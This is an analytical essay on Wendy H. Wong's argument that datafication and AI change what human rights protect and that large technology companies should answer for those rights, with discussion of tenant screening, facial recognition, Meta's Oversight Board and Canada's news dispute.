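# Wendy H. Wong's argument that data-intensive AI changes what "human" means in human rights

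## The human rights system and the data that Wong says it did not foresee

Wendy H. Wong, a political scientist, argues that the constant recording of daily life as digital data has changed the person whom human rights protect, and that states are no longer the only actors that should answer for those rights. She proposes returning to the four values behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and asking what they require now, instead of adding one right after another. She makes the argument most fully in her book *We, the Data* (2023).

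Wong holds a research chair in datafication at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus, which named her a researcher of the year in 2024 (UBC Okanagan News, 2024, *Championing human rights in a world of artificial intelligence*). Her two earlier books, *Internal Affairs* and *The Authority Trap*, are about non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that work across borders, and she turned to artificial intelligence (AI) later. The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a University of Toronto centre, supported the early drafting of her book on AI. In an interview with the institute (2023), Wong said the project began with a conversation with a former adviser about what AI was doing to human life. She began to read what technologists wrote on the subject and found that they often left out the social and political consequences.

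Wong studies global norms, the shared expectations about acceptable behaviour that are not legally binding but can still change what governments do. In her account, activists put torture, land mines and the small arms trade on the world's agenda by taking on organising work that no individual would take on alone. She sees data as a similar problem. One person's data are worth almost nothing to a company that holds the data of millions, so one person has nothing to bargain with. She also says that human rights campaigns do best when they repeat the same message everywhere, which probably helps to explain why she centres the book on four values and leaves the dozens of existing rights in the background. She calls the book "agenda setting", and it makes most sense as a proposal about what people should demand.

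### The system of 1948

The General Assembly of the United Nations (UN) adopted the Universal Declaration, a text of thirty short articles, on 10 December 1948. No state voted against it, and eight abstained: the Soviet Union and its allies, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The Declaration is not a treaty. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the drafting commission, told the Assembly before the vote that it did not purport to be a statement of law, as the Harvard law professor Mary Ann Glendon (2004) recounts in *The Rule of Law in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*. Later treaties created binding obligations, above all two covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights.

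States negotiate and ratify human rights treaties, so they carry the duties in them. The individual is called the rights-holder and the state the duty-bearer. The state must respect rights (it may not torture a prisoner), protect them (it must stop an employer from enslaving workers) and fulfil them (it must see that children have schools). The focus was on governments because, before the Universal Declaration, states had commonly held that their treatment of their own citizens was nobody else's business. The Declaration's preamble rejected that view, as Glendon (1998) explains in *Knowing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*.

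Wong objects that this arrangement leaves out the companies that now gather most of the data, since international law rarely applies to them. However, in the proclamation that opens the Declaration, the Assembly asked "every individual and every organ of society" to strive for the rights it contains. On any ordinary reading, this includes companies, but it does not give them a duty that a court can enforce.

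### Cassin's portico and the four values

René Cassin, a French jurist who had been Charles de Gaulle's chief legal adviser during the war, gave the Declaration much of its structure. John Humphrey, a Canadian official at the UN, had compiled the first draft from research on many countries' laws. Cassin wanted readers to see more than a list in the result, and he compared it to the portico of a temple. The preamble is the flight of steps. Dignity, liberty, equality and brotherhood, which come from Articles 1 and 2, are the foundation blocks, and four columns stand on them:

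- the personal liberties, such as freedom from slavery and torture (Articles 3 to 11);
- rights in a person's relations with others, among them privacy, family life and property (Articles 12 to 17);
- freedom of religion, expression and assembly, with the right to take part in government (Articles 18 to 21);
- economic, social and cultural rights, including education (Articles 22 to 27).

The last three articles form the pediment, which ties rights to duties and to the social order that they need.

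Wong reprints a drawing of Cassin's portico from Glendon's history of the Declaration and bases her argument on its lowest layer, the foundation blocks. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that most people who bring human rights into a discussion of AI talk about privacy or freedom of expression. Each of these is a single article in the portico, one in the second column and one in the third. Wong expects the effect of data on any particular right to keep changing as AI advances, and she chose the foundation blocks because she wanted tools that would last longer.

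In a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Wong writes that the creators of the Declaration "identified four foundational values". The record supports a weaker claim, because the portico was the explanation of one drafter, Cassin, and his own list varied. At a meeting on 11 June 1947, he proposed "two or three fundamental principles", which the UN Commission on Human Rights (1947), in its *Summary record of the 2nd meeting*, listed as the unity of the human race, the right to be treated like every other human being, and solidarity and fraternity. The list omitted liberty and dignity, and Charles Malik of Lebanon was the one who asked for more about dignity. The historian Johannes Morsink notes in *Article by Article* that by late 1948 Cassin was telling the General Assembly that the Declaration rested on liberty, equality and fraternity, which again left out dignity.

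The other drafters mostly avoided the subject. Glendon (1999), in *Foundations of Human Rights*, found that in two years of work they had surprisingly few discussions of why human beings have rights. When Malik and his Chinese colleague Peng-chun Chang tried to start one, Hansa Mehta of India told them there was no need to enter "this maze of ideology". Humphrey said the Secretariat's draft was based on "no philosophy whatsoever". Many scholars have since concluded that the Declaration has one ultimate value, dignity, from which everything else follows.

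The four values are therefore a respectable reading of the text by one of the people who shaped it, rather than something the drafters agreed on. This takes some authority away from Wong's argument but otherwise weakens it little, because all four ideas appear in Article 1, and a campaigner can appeal to that article without proving what eighteen delegates had in mind. Glendon also found that the drafters expected new rights to emerge and old ones to need reformulating, which gives some justification for updating their work, by Wong's method or another.

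Wong thinks the four words too large for simple definitions and offers a short gloss of each.

| Word in 1948 | Wong's word | Sense in the Declaration | Wong's gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Autonomy | People are free from birth; no government grants them their freedom | Acting unencumbered in the world, and making and acting on choices freely |
| Dignity | Dignity | An inherent worth, which states recognise and do not confer | The worth of a person, in feeling and in treatment |
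| Equality | Equality | The same rights for everyone, without distinction by race, sex, religion or other status | Treatment without discrimination and up to a certain baseline |
| Brotherhood | Community | A spirit in which people should act towards one another | Sociality and membership |

The drafters meant "born free and equal" as an ideal, not a description of the world. In the 1948 debates, the Soviet delegate objected that people had plainly not been born free and equal under feudalism. Lebanon then suggested adding that people also "remain" so, and Roosevelt answered that this was obviously untrue. In Morsink's account, Cassin replied that the committee represented the human community and was competent to proclaim an ideal. Wong takes the same view of what rights are for, quoting the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who says human rights are less about how people are than about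 "what they might become".

Wong replaces "liberty" with "autonomy" and "brotherhood" with "community", and the second change alters the meaning more. She prefers "autonomy" because it stresses human agency, and it is close in meaning to "liberty". "Brotherhood" had already bothered people in the 1940s, when Bodil Begtrup, who led the UN's Commission on the Status of Women, got the drafters to replace "like brothers" with "in a spirit of brotherhood". "Community" removes the remaining gendered word. But brotherhood in Article 1 is a way of behaving that people owe to one another, including strangers, whereas community in Wong's gloss is closer to a group that a person belongs to, which can exclude strangers. The residents of a street, for example, can form a close community and still treat everyone who walks through it as a suspect.

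### Datafication and the video doorbell

Datafication is the recording, analysis and storage of people's everyday activities as digital data. Wong calls the person whose activities are recorded the "data source" and the organisation that chooses to record them the "data collector". She distinguishes datafication, which records nearly everything a person does in a day, from earlier technologies such as railways, electrification and the shipping container, which changed economies and relationships by changing what was possible.

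Wong dates the explosion of such data to around the mid-2000s. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that twenty years before the book, people had no smartphones and Google had not begun to track what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls "behavioral surplus", meaning data about users beyond what a service needs to work. The date is rough because it rests on these two landmarks rather than a measurement of how much data was collected. It is precise enough for her argument, since any plausible date falls decades after the Declaration and the covenants.

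Wong calls the quality that makes these data difficult "stickiness", as in gum on the sole of a shoe. Her book opens with the example of video doorbells, particularly those made by Ring, the market leader, which Amazon bought in 2018 for more than $1 billion. She invents a family, the Madeups, who buy a Ring to greet couriers and see the children come home. After parcel thefts on their street, they widen the camera's coverage and share footage on Ring's neighbourhood app. Then the mother, Claire, counts about fifty video doorbells on a ten-minute walk to the grocery store. Her husband sees no harm, since nobody in the family is doing anything wrong.

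Wong lists four parts of stickiness, both in the interview and in her summary of the book. The first is that the data are about mundane acts. The doorbells record people walking to a shop or coming back from school, and nobody can give up these activities to avoid a camera. Claire notices that the cameras mostly record children, customers of the local bars and shops, and people who have to walk or take public transport to work. Few of these people chose to have a doorbell camera on the street.

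Wong also calls the data "effectively forever". She concedes that collectors may delete some of them, but argues that the people they came from cannot know whether this has happened. A Ring owner with a subscription can download a clip and keep it indefinitely, and a pedestrian in the clip will never learn whether the owner did. Her claim is therefore more about what people can find out and control than about how long storage lasts. Rules on deletion could weaken the claim if someone outside the company could check compliance.

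Wong's real-life example of data's permanence is Rafaela Aldaco, who lost a place in a housing programme when a screening company, RentGrow, reported an expunged battery conviction from when she was eighteen. Aldaco sued RentGrow and lost. The example is strong, but the record was of an old kind, since a court deliberately created it and the event was not mundane. The newer element was the copies in private databases, which the expungement did not reach.

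Third, the data are linked. Clips of Claire from fifty doors could together show where she goes and when, though a single clip reveals very little. Wong reported in 2023 that Ring had partnerships with at least 1,800 American law enforcement agencies. Police could once ask owners for footage directly through a portal. After 2021 they had to post their requests publicly on the app, though they could still go to Ring with a warrant. Data can also be linked incorrectly. When Samantha Johnson looked for an apartment in Oregon in 2018, an automated background check merged her with five other women, one of them in jail at the time, and attributed their burglaries and drug charges to her. She got a home only because she persuaded a landlord in person.

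The last property is co-creation, which Wong thinks may be the stickiest. Data about a person exist only if the person does something and somebody else decides to record it. The footage of Claire, for example, required both her walk and the neighbour's camera. Wong concludes that neither side is the sole owner, so there can be "a clear harm or effect" with no clear owner to complain of it. The doorbell complicates her scheme of one source and one collector. The neighbour bought the camera and pointed it at the pavement, but Ring designed the system and runs the service, so it is unclear which of them is the collector. A rule that bound only Ring would not cover what the neighbour chose to do.

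These properties explain why Wong says that governments built the human rights system for "a very analog world". In the book she goes further and writes that the four values have so far been anchored in physical integrity, in bodies that act, think and learn. This overstates the role of the body, because Article 12 of the Declaration protects privacy, correspondence, honour and reputation. The drafters knew that people could do harm with information. But Article 12 protects against arbitrary interference and attacks, which describes an opened letter or a slander much better than fifty neighbours who each had an understandable reason to put up a camera. If the system misses something, it is the harm that builds up from many small recordings, none of which looks like an attack.

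### Where AI comes in

In Wong's account, AI needs computing power, new algorithms and data. Public discussion dwells on the first two, and she wants to draw attention back to data because so much of it comes from people. AI's need for data also explains why collectors want records of even dull activities. Data on one person are of little use to a company, but data on millions let it sort people into groups and predict what each group's members will do. People don't choose their group and usually don't know it exists. UBC Okanagan News gives Wong's example of software that predicts where police should patrol. The software learns from records of past patrols, so if officers have spent most of their time in poorer neighbourhoods, it will predict more crime there.

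Wong concludes from this that "if we regulate data, we're effectively regulating algorithms". This is convincing for systems that exist to make predictions about people, such as tenant screening, patrol planning or facial recognition, because they can do little without records of people. It is less convincing for a system trained to prove theorems or write software.

The four properties fit chatbots only in part. Wong mentions that systems like ChatGPT use people's data as free material, but much of what such systems learn from is text that somebody wrote on purpose. The author of an essay on a website made it alone, and copyright law usually gives it an owner. Two of the four properties, that data record mundane acts and that a second party decides to record them, therefore hardly apply. Both do apply to what users type into the chatbot. People ask it about their health, their work and their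 marriages in the course of an ordinary day, and the company that runs it decides what to keep.

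## How data change the person whom rights protect

Wong argues for going back to the four values because she thinks people have so far based them on physical integrity. She argues that data work in ways that are "not always easily tied to physical transgressions". A company can therefore make it harder for people to live by those values without touching anyone.

Political scientists usually use "physical integrity rights" only for protection from torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. Wong's sense also includes thinking and learning. It has to, because freedom of religion and the right to education were never about the safety of the body. Article 12 counts against even this wider version, but a weaker one is defensible. Most of the abuses that human rights campaigners have fought happen to a particular person at a particular time, and the victim knows about them. A prisoner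 knows that guards have beaten him, and an editor knows that the police have closed her newspaper. A person whom a screening program labels a bad tenant may get only a polite refusal, and so may not know about the label. On this reading, the premise is about how people find out that someone has wronged them, and the body matters because it is where they usually notice.

### Datafication as a constitutive shift

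Two years before the book, Wong co-wrote a paper with a stronger claim. In *We Haven't Gone Paperless Yet*, Posada, Weller and Wong (2021) call datafication a "constitutive shift in social and political relations", meaning that changes in power come with changes in the identity of individuals and groups. They think that economic work on what firms gain from data and ethical work on surveillance and fairness both miss something about how data change the way people deal with one another.

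A harmful practice damages somebody's interests, so calling a practice harmful assumes that we know who the person is and what their interests are. But a practice can also be constitutive, meaning that it helps make people and groups what they are and so changes which interests exist. The paper takes its examples from the printing press. The political scientist Benedict Anderson argued that newspapers helped strangers think of themselves as members of one nation. Nobody can feel wronged as a member of a nation until people think of themselves that way. In Russia, the presses created an occupation that had hardly existed fifty years earlier, and by 1905 its members were leading the fight against censorship.

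A constitutive change can be good, bad or both, and the paper predicts that datafication will have both good and bad effects. Wong doesn't oppose data collection as such. In The Creative Process interview *Does privacy exist anymore?*, she said more environmental data would help scientists model the effects of climate change.

Posada and colleagues draw three parallels between print and datafication. Print turned listeners into private readers, and datafication has moved much of social life onto servers where algorithms archive and predict out of users' sight. Print shifted control of knowledge from the Church and the state to printers, while datafication has strengthened private companies and weakened states. Both technologies let people form communities across long distances, though algorithms may also cut those communities off from everyone else. In each case, they argue, the technology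 first spreads power and then new actors concentrate it again. For example, the American government paid for the early internet, and a few companies later came to dominate search, social media and app stores.

The evidence is better for the change in power than for the change in identity. The paper names the companies and explains how they gained their position, but it doesn't compare how people understood themselves before and after datafication. Historians of print had centuries to look back on, while datafication, by Wong's dating, was about fifteen years old in 2021. Unlike printed books, however, phones and search engines record their users all the time, which supports the argument because it means datafication can affect individuals in a way that print could not.

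### Four assumptions about the person

Wong's examples call into question four assumptions in the older picture of the person: that a person ends where their body does, that people can leave their past behind, that they are gone when they die, and that they know which groups they belong to. Wong doesn't list these assumptions herself or arrange her chapters around them.

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists in a database. The person doesn't have to be present or know about the search. Wong gives the technology a chapter because faces are ordinary but also central to how people understand dignity.

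Her main example in the 2021 paper is Clearview AI, a company that said it had collected three billion images of faces from websites such as Facebook, YouTube and Venmo. Users had often uploaded the pictures themselves, for other reasons. Posada and colleagues report that Clearview worked with more than 2,400 law enforcement agencies, and note that it is unclear how anyone could get out of such a database. Photography separated faces from bodies long ago, but a photograph of a stranger used to be nearly useless until somebody recognised the person. With a large enough database, a face can identify someone as a name does, but the person can't change it.

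The paper also mentions false arrests of Black men and a set of British facial recognition trials with a reported accuracy of 19.05%. A wrongful arrest is a physical event, so these cases don't illustrate harm that bypasses the body. They also depend on mistakes, and the software has improved a great deal since. Better software weakens the complaint about equality if it makes fewer errors with some races than it used to, but it strengthens the complaint about autonomy, because a person who wants to attend a protest unnoticed is worse off when the system recognises everybody correctly.

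Wong's main example of a past that people cannot escape is the case of Rafaela Aldaco, but Wong gets an important fact wrong when she writes that the courts had expunged Aldaco's record. Judge Easterbrook (2019), who wrote the federal appeals court's decision in *Aldaco v. RentGrow*, wrote that Aldaco could have asked for an expungement but never did.

Aldaco pleaded guilty to battery in 1996 and received six months' supervision. The state court dismissed the charge when she completed it, but the record remained. Nineteen years later, RentGrow reported the record to a landlord whose rules excluded anyone with a history of battery or assault. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act bars screening companies from reporting most adverse information after seven years, but it sets no time limit for reporting convictions. Aldaco argued that Illinois did not count her sentence as a conviction. Easterbrook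 held that federal law determined what counted as a conviction and that a guilty plea qualified.

RentGrow's only mistake was reporting the sentence as sixty months. But Aldaco had complained only that the record was not hers, which was false, and the landlord would have refused her whatever the sentence's length. The case is still hard, since a mother of two lost a home over something she had done at eighteen. But digital storage had little to do with why her conviction could still be reported, since Congress had exempted convictions from the time limit on reporting most negative information about a person.

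The Markup's *When Zombie Data Costs You a Home* (2020) describes cases that fit Wong's point better. Helen Stokes said that two housing complexes for older people had turned her away over arrests that had already been expunged. RealPage, another screening company, paid more than $1 million in 2018 to settle the class action that she led. Brian Miller had gotten three felony convictions expunged, but according to his lawsuit they still appeared on a report, along with 26 other "felonies" that were really disciplinary infractions from his time in prison. He alleged that the screening company had taken its data from the prison system's public website instead of from the courts. If these accounts are right, copies of the records remained in circulation after the expungements.

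Since 2010, Pennsylvania's courts have sold their records to data brokers on condition that the brokers apply weekly updates, including expungements. The courts audit the brokers and cut off those that do not comply. A lawyer at a legal aid organisation in Philadelphia told The Markup that expunged cases now rarely turn up in private background checks there. The method works because the courts are the source of the records and know who has bought them, whereas nobody has a list of the people who have downloaded a clip from a video doorbell.

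Samantha Johnson had a different problem, because a background check confused her with five other women and attached other people's records to her name. Kirchner and Goldstein (2020), in *How Automated Background Checks Freeze Out Renters*, list charges from Minnesota, Kentucky and Arkansas. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already required screening companies to use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, so the law covered this kind of harm even though it failed to prevent it. Wong makes a better point about how Johnson resolved the problem, which was by talking to a landlord face to face. Not everyone gets that chance or is equally likely to be believed, and Wong says race, class and occupation can make data stickier for some people than for others.

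Wong also has a chapter on people who hope for digital immortality and on chatbots built from the data of real people. Given enough of a dead woman's messages, a language model can answer her daughter in a style resembling the mother's. Wong objects that people currently have no way to opt out of such uses before they die. The law often does little to protect the dead. The European Union's data protection regulation, for example, does not cover them, though member states may make their own rules.

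This is a real gap, but filling it doesn't require assuming that a person continues after death. The chatbot is not the mother, and she can no longer want anything. But a decision she made, or could have made, while alive can outlast her, and legal systems have long respected such decisions in wills and in rules on organ donation. Co-creation makes the problem harder. The messages are half of a conversation with her daughter, so letting the mother forbid the chatbot would also limit what the daughter may do with messages she received.

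Wong's case is strongest on the groups that algorithms create. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids distinctions by race, sex, religion or other status, and people mostly know these things about themselves. A lender's software might instead group people who apply late at night and have recently changed their phone number, and offer them worse terms. "Other status" may be broad enough to cover this group, but someone would first have to discover that it exists.

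The problem is worse given Wong's own research on activism. In her account, new norms come from people who organise, and the members of an unknown group cannot organise. This changes the rights-holder's position in a way that has no close parallel in the cases of Aldaco and Johnson, who both learned why they had been refused.

When Posada and colleagues write about community, they mostly mean a different kind of group, the people whom recommendation algorithms bring together because they like similar things. They describe "Pizzagate", a 2016 conspiracy theory about child trafficking in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. It spread on Reddit, 4Chan and Facebook until a man entered the restaurant and fired a rifle. The believers knew they shared a cause, so the episode provides evidence about misinformation but little about how people are sorted without knowing it. Posada and colleagues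 also concede that scholars disagree about whether "filter bubble" is a good term for what such algorithms do.

### Has the human changed, or only the conditions?

Wong writes that Big Tech's pursuit of data "has altered our very humanity", but she also says, more modestly, that her chapters are meant to show how datafication changes human experiences. Her examples support the more modest claim. Aldaco wanted a second chance. People wanted second chances, and wanted to pass through a street without being identified, long before there were databases. Other people can now frustrate these wishes more easily, and it is harder to notice when they do.

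*Lecture I* (2024), a work of political philosophy, accomplishes a lot with only the modest claim that technology changes the conditions under which people associate. It introduces the "Algorithmic City", the network of social relations that now run through algorithms, and asks how power operates there and whether anyone can exercise it properly. The lecture begins with the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote a century ago that steam and electricity had transformed these conditions. Dewey thought this was reason enough to revise political philosophy, without needing to claim that steam had also changed what a person is.

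*Queering AI* (2024) takes the opposite view, that being captured as data is "inseparable from the human experience in late modernity". In this account the self arises through relations with others, and human bodies merge with data. If that is right, Wong can say that the meaning of "human" really has changed. But a right is a claim that one party holds against another, and if the collectors' data partly make up the self, it is harder to say whom the collectors wrong when they sort and label the data. Wong rejects the term "data subject", which *Queering AI* uses, because it makes people sound passive. She wants them to be stakeholders who can object to what collectors do, which requires some separation between people and the data.

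A position between these two suits Wong better than either: human beings are much the same as in 1948, but what each value requires in practice has changed. Courts have reasoned like this before. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights held that telephone calls fell under "private life" and "correspondence", though the European Convention on Human Rights does not mention telephones. Wong's proposal to reinterpret the four values does not require a new idea of the human being any more than that ruling did.

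Wong could reply that the conditions people live in eventually change them. Children who expect any clip of themselves to resurface at a job interview may grow into more cautious adults, and autonomy is partly a learned habit. This is plausible, and it is the best use of the word "constitutive", but it is an empirical claim that needs evidence about people who grew up with and without constant recording. Until that evidence exists, "altered our very humanity" is an overstatement.

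### Language models that learn from fewer people

Wong applies the argument to language models in *Don't Forget That There Are People in the Data*, a response in the journal *Critical AI* to the computer scientist Samuel R. Bowman. Bowman wrote *Eight Things to Know About Large Language Models* (2023).

AI training may rely less on data from people than it once did. Developers now train models partly on synthetic data, meaning text or images that other models have produced. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the task is a mathematics problem or a piece of software, a program can check the answer, and no person has to provide an example. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, a model released in January 2025, without first showing it solutions worked out by people. If AI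 can improve like this, Wong's premise that AI depends on records of human life looks increasingly weak.

R1-Zero still depended on people, because it started from a model that had learned from an enormous quantity of human text. Synthetic text does too, since it comes from models with a similar history. But this dependence does little to support Wong's argument, because each person's contribution to a new proof is so small and indirect that it is hard to see what right it could give them.

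A better reply distinguishes the data used to train a model from the data it is given about a particular person. Engineers could train a facial recognition system entirely on computer-generated faces, and it would still need a picture of Claire Madeup to recognise her. A model could learn to reason from mathematics alone, but a landlord using it to screen tenants would still have to give it the applicants' records. A more capable model can probably infer more from fewer records, so people could become more exposed even if less of the training data came from people. All four assumptions about the person concern this later stage, when somebody uses a system on a particular individual.

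Trial and error also works badly for questions about people. Drew Sarrett, a consumer lawyer, pointed out to The Markup that a landlord who rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have been a good tenant. No program can check whether someone would be a good tenant the way it can check a proof. A company that wants to predict how tenants will behave needs records of past tenants' behavior.

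This reply defends the claim about the person but not Wong's broader statement that regulating data regulates algorithms. That statement was already doubtful for systems that write software.

### Why this is not a case for machine rights

Some writers on AI and transhumanism (the project of enhancing people beyond their present biological limits) want rights to depend less on being human. They argue that if rights depend on the capacity to reason or feel, a sufficiently capable machine might have them too. Readers could mistake the phrase "extending human rights beyond our physical selves", from the publisher's description of Wong's book, for a version of this view.

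Wong extends the protection of human rights to data about people, but the rights still belong to the people. She argues that these data deserve care because they come from human beings who have rights, and her argument gives neither the data nor the software a claim of its own. She quotes the communications scholar Laura DeNardis as writing that the digital world would keep running if humans vanished. Wong answers that it would have no use without people.

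Suppose a woman asked before she died that nobody build a chatbot from her messages, but someone did, and her family now wants to delete it. A defender of machine rights would have to ask whether deletion wrongs the chatbot, whereas on Wong's view only the wishes of the woman and the people she wrote to count.

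## Why Wong says states are no longer the only actors to hold responsible

Human rights treaties place their duties on states. Wong thinks this arrangement is outdated, because large technology companies now do some of what governments do. For example, a woman who wants nobody to turn her messages into a chatbot needs someone with a duty to respect that wish, but the chatbot would probably be built by a company, not a state.

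Wong uses "governing" to mean creating order around shared expectations, which involves setting rules and finding ways to enforce them. Technology companies do this on their platforms, where their access rules determine who may do what and their algorithms determine what people see. She concludes that these companies govern, and that people should hold them responsible as governors.

### How a company can govern

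In *Big Tech*, Wong (2024) starts with small cases. Twitter limited messages to 140 characters, then to 280, and now, as X, lets paying users write more. Apple controls the store where iPhone owners get their apps, and for years it took a 30 percent commission from developers. Nobody elected the people who made these rules, but anyone who wants to use these products has to follow them.

This kind of influence comes from more than wealth. A rich mining company can lobby a government, but it cannot change how a billion people talk to each other by altering a setting. Wong therefore finds the word "monopoly" too narrow. By her reasoning, breaking up Meta would leave several smaller companies making the rules, and their users would have no more say than before.

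In her summary of the book, Wong wrote that Meta reached more than 3 billion people, far more than any government rules over. Meta reported 3.54 billion daily users in its results for the third quarter of 2025. Chatbots have since reached a similar scale. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, and a month later PPC Land reported that Alphabet had announced that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Chatbot companies also make rules, since they decide which requests their models should refuse and what to keep from each conversation.

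These numbers measure how many people a company reaches, but not how much power it has over each of them. A state can tax and imprison people, while Meta's rules mostly stop mattering to a user who closes the app. Wong would answer that people cannot easily leave because they have built their lives around these services, while losing one user hardly affects the company. This answer is convincing for a shopkeeper whose customers all order through WhatsApp, but much less so when the rule in question only limits the length of a post.

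The argument also covers fewer companies than Wong's definition of Big Tech, which includes many small companies. RentGrow, which reported Rafaela Aldaco's conviction, doesn't run a platform that people depend on for their social lives. Legislators don't need a theory of private government to justify changing what RentGrow may report, which they can do by amending the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

### Power without authority

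Wong spent much of 2025 lecturing on how Big Tech governs. Political scientists usually say that states govern through power and authority, and other actors through authority alone. Amnesty International, for example, can't force a government to release a prisoner, but officials may listen because they think it has a right to speak on the matter. In the University of British Columbia's *Law @ UBC Distinguished Speaker Lecture with Wendy H. Wong* (2025), she argued that technology companies break this pattern because they can get people to do things without anyone believing they have a right to rule.

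Her 2024 essay was less clear on this point. In it she wrote that platforms lack authority, but also described their place in everyday life as the source of their authority. The lectures settle the matter in favour of power. According to McMaster University's *Research in Progress Seminar* (2025), she analysed this power with four categories from the political scientists Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall. Applied to technology companies, they might look like this:

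- compulsory power is direct control over someone, as when Meta disables an account;
- institutional power works at a distance through rules, as when Apple's terms affect which apps developers bother to build;
- structural power comes from the positions people hold towards one another, such as data source and data collector;
- productive power shapes how people understand themselves and the world, as a news feed may do over many years.

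Productive power is the kind of power closest to Wong's claim that datafication changes who people are, but also the hardest to demonstrate. Even without productive power, the distinction between power and authority is useful because it affects which tactics will work. Human rights groups often try to shame offenders, which works best on those who need others to think well of them. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told the US Congress in 2021 that the platform harmed children, but Meta has gained hundreds of millions of users since then.

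### The legal gap

States that ratify human rights treaties must report regularly to UN committees, and some also let individuals bring complaints against them. Companies face nothing equivalent. The nearest thing is the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which grew out of the work of John Ruggie, a political scientist whom Wong cites as an ally.

In *Big Tech Companies’ Obligations under International Human Rights Law*, the international lawyer Shany (2025) explains how the Principles divide responsibilities between states and companies. States must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights, and both should help provide victims with a remedy. To respect rights, a company should avoid harming people, look for possible harm in advance and address any harm it is involved in. This responsibility holds even where the local government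 neglects its own duties. But it is "soft law", a standard that no court can enforce directly, and it does not include the wider duties to protect and fulfil rights.

Negotiators at the UN have been working on a binding treaty since 2014. Under the draft of July 2023, states would have to make companies liable for abuses in their domestic courts. Shany points out that the duties in international law would still fall on states, and that a victim could not take a company before an international body. This would disappoint anyone who wants companies to have the same legal standing as states, though it would matter less to a victim who won damages in a domestic court.

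Shany gives a better reason than Meta's size for treating technology companies as special. Some newer rights, such as the right to move one's data between services, depend on things that only the company can do. However, he finds no clear theoretical basis in the current framework for applying human rights law directly to businesses. UN experts have tried to proceed without one. By 2023 the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression had joined in sending at least fourteen letters to technology companies about individual complaints, and the companies replied only sporadically.

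### Meta's Oversight Board

Wong's main example of a company taking on a government's work is the Oversight Board, which began operating in 2020. The Harvard law professor Noah Feldman proposed it to review what Facebook and Instagram remove or leave up. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on particular posts but can reject its advice on general policy. Wong counted 34 cases decided by February 2023, a tiny number compared with how many posts Meta's moderators judge in a day.

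The Board applies Meta's own rules and values together with human rights law. It reviews a restriction as a court would review government censorship, asking whether the rule was clear and had a legitimate aim, and whether the restriction was necessary and proportionate. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely. The Board upheld the suspension but told Facebook to set a time limit, and Facebook chose two years.

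In another case, the Board considered a post about the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan's isolation in prison. It was particularly worried about removals in countries with weak protections for speech. Shany sees a reversal of roles here, because the Guiding Principles rely on states to restrain companies, whereas the Board expected a company to make up for states' failings.

Meta pays for the Board through a trust fund. Wong stresses that this keeps the two at arm's length, and that the Board has proved some of its early critics wrong. Shany is also impressed by the Board's decisions, but notes that Meta could stop refilling the fund and alone determines what the Board may review. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily. The Board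 could still overrule Meta on individual posts, but had no power over the new rules.

In January 2026, the Board took up its first case on whether Meta may permanently disable a user's account. Wong wrote in 2024 that she saw no reason why other companies would not go further in the same direction. A year later, Shany found that no other large technology company had created such a board or accepted Meta's invitation to join this one. He also questions how widely the model can apply. Removing a post resembles state censorship, so judges' existing tests apply easily, but judges have no ready-made tests for many decisions that companies make with AI.

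The legal scholar Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, warns that companies can co-opt human rights by turning them into a self-administered checklist. UN investigators found that Facebook played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. Facebook then commissioned an outside assessment, which, in Su's account, cleared it of causing or contributing to any harm. Two researchers later concluded that the assessors had not properly examined the most important effects.

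Su also describes Nevsun, a Canadian company with a mine in Eritrea. An auditor reported in 2015 that the risk of child labour there was remote. Eritrean workers who alleged torture had to turn to a state's court for a hearing, and in 2020 Canada's Supreme Court allowed them to sue Nevsun in Canada.

The Oversight Board is better than these audits because it publishes its reasons and often rules against Meta, which funds it. But Su's warning applies to how Meta set it up. Meta chooses which of its decisions the Board may review, so Meta can look accountable while keeping the most important decisions to itself.

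### The Canadian news dispute

Wong's example of companies governing badly is Google and Meta's response to Canada's Online News Act. The Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, requires the largest platforms to pay news outlets whose work they carry. Both companies said they would block news instead. Wong argued that this would deny millions of people access to news and so affect freedom of expression and conscience, along with the rights that depend on them.

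Only Meta went through with it, removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023, while wildfires were forcing people out of their homes in Yellowknife and around Kelowna, where Wong teaches. Google kept its links and agreed that November to pay C$100 million a year. Meta's block was still in place two years later, and in February 2026 a writer in Policy Options called for Parliament to repeal the Act.

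Wong overstates the loss, since Canadians could still go to any newspaper's website. But many had relied on Facebook for local news, and one company's decision cut off that source. It is hard to say that Meta broke any human rights rule, because companies have no duty to supply news. Nor did it break the Act, which applies only to platforms that carry news.

One company paid under the law and the other responded with a boycott, probably because news matters more to a search engine than to a social network. A government's power over a platform therefore depends partly on how much the company would lose by withdrawing the service.

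### Why Wong wants data stakeholders

If companies govern people, those people need some standing to object. Wong objects to the term "data subject" partly because subjects have no part in making the rules they live under. Citizens do, but, as Wong writes, "We are not citizens of corporations." Shareholders have votes, but not everyone can afford shares. She settles on "stakeholder", someone entitled to a say in how companies collect and use data because the data are about that person's life. This entitlement comes from human rights, so it doesn't depend on owning shares or being a citizen of a particular country.

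People don't organise just because they have an interest in something, as the Madeups discover with their doorbell. When Claire switches off its recording functions, her son Jack objects that they now own a very expensive doorbell and that every other camera on the street still works. His brother Corey asks whether someone shouldn't start. Both have a point, because this is a collective-action problem. Everyone on the street might be better off without any cameras, but each family that acts alone gives up its own camera and gains almost nothing.

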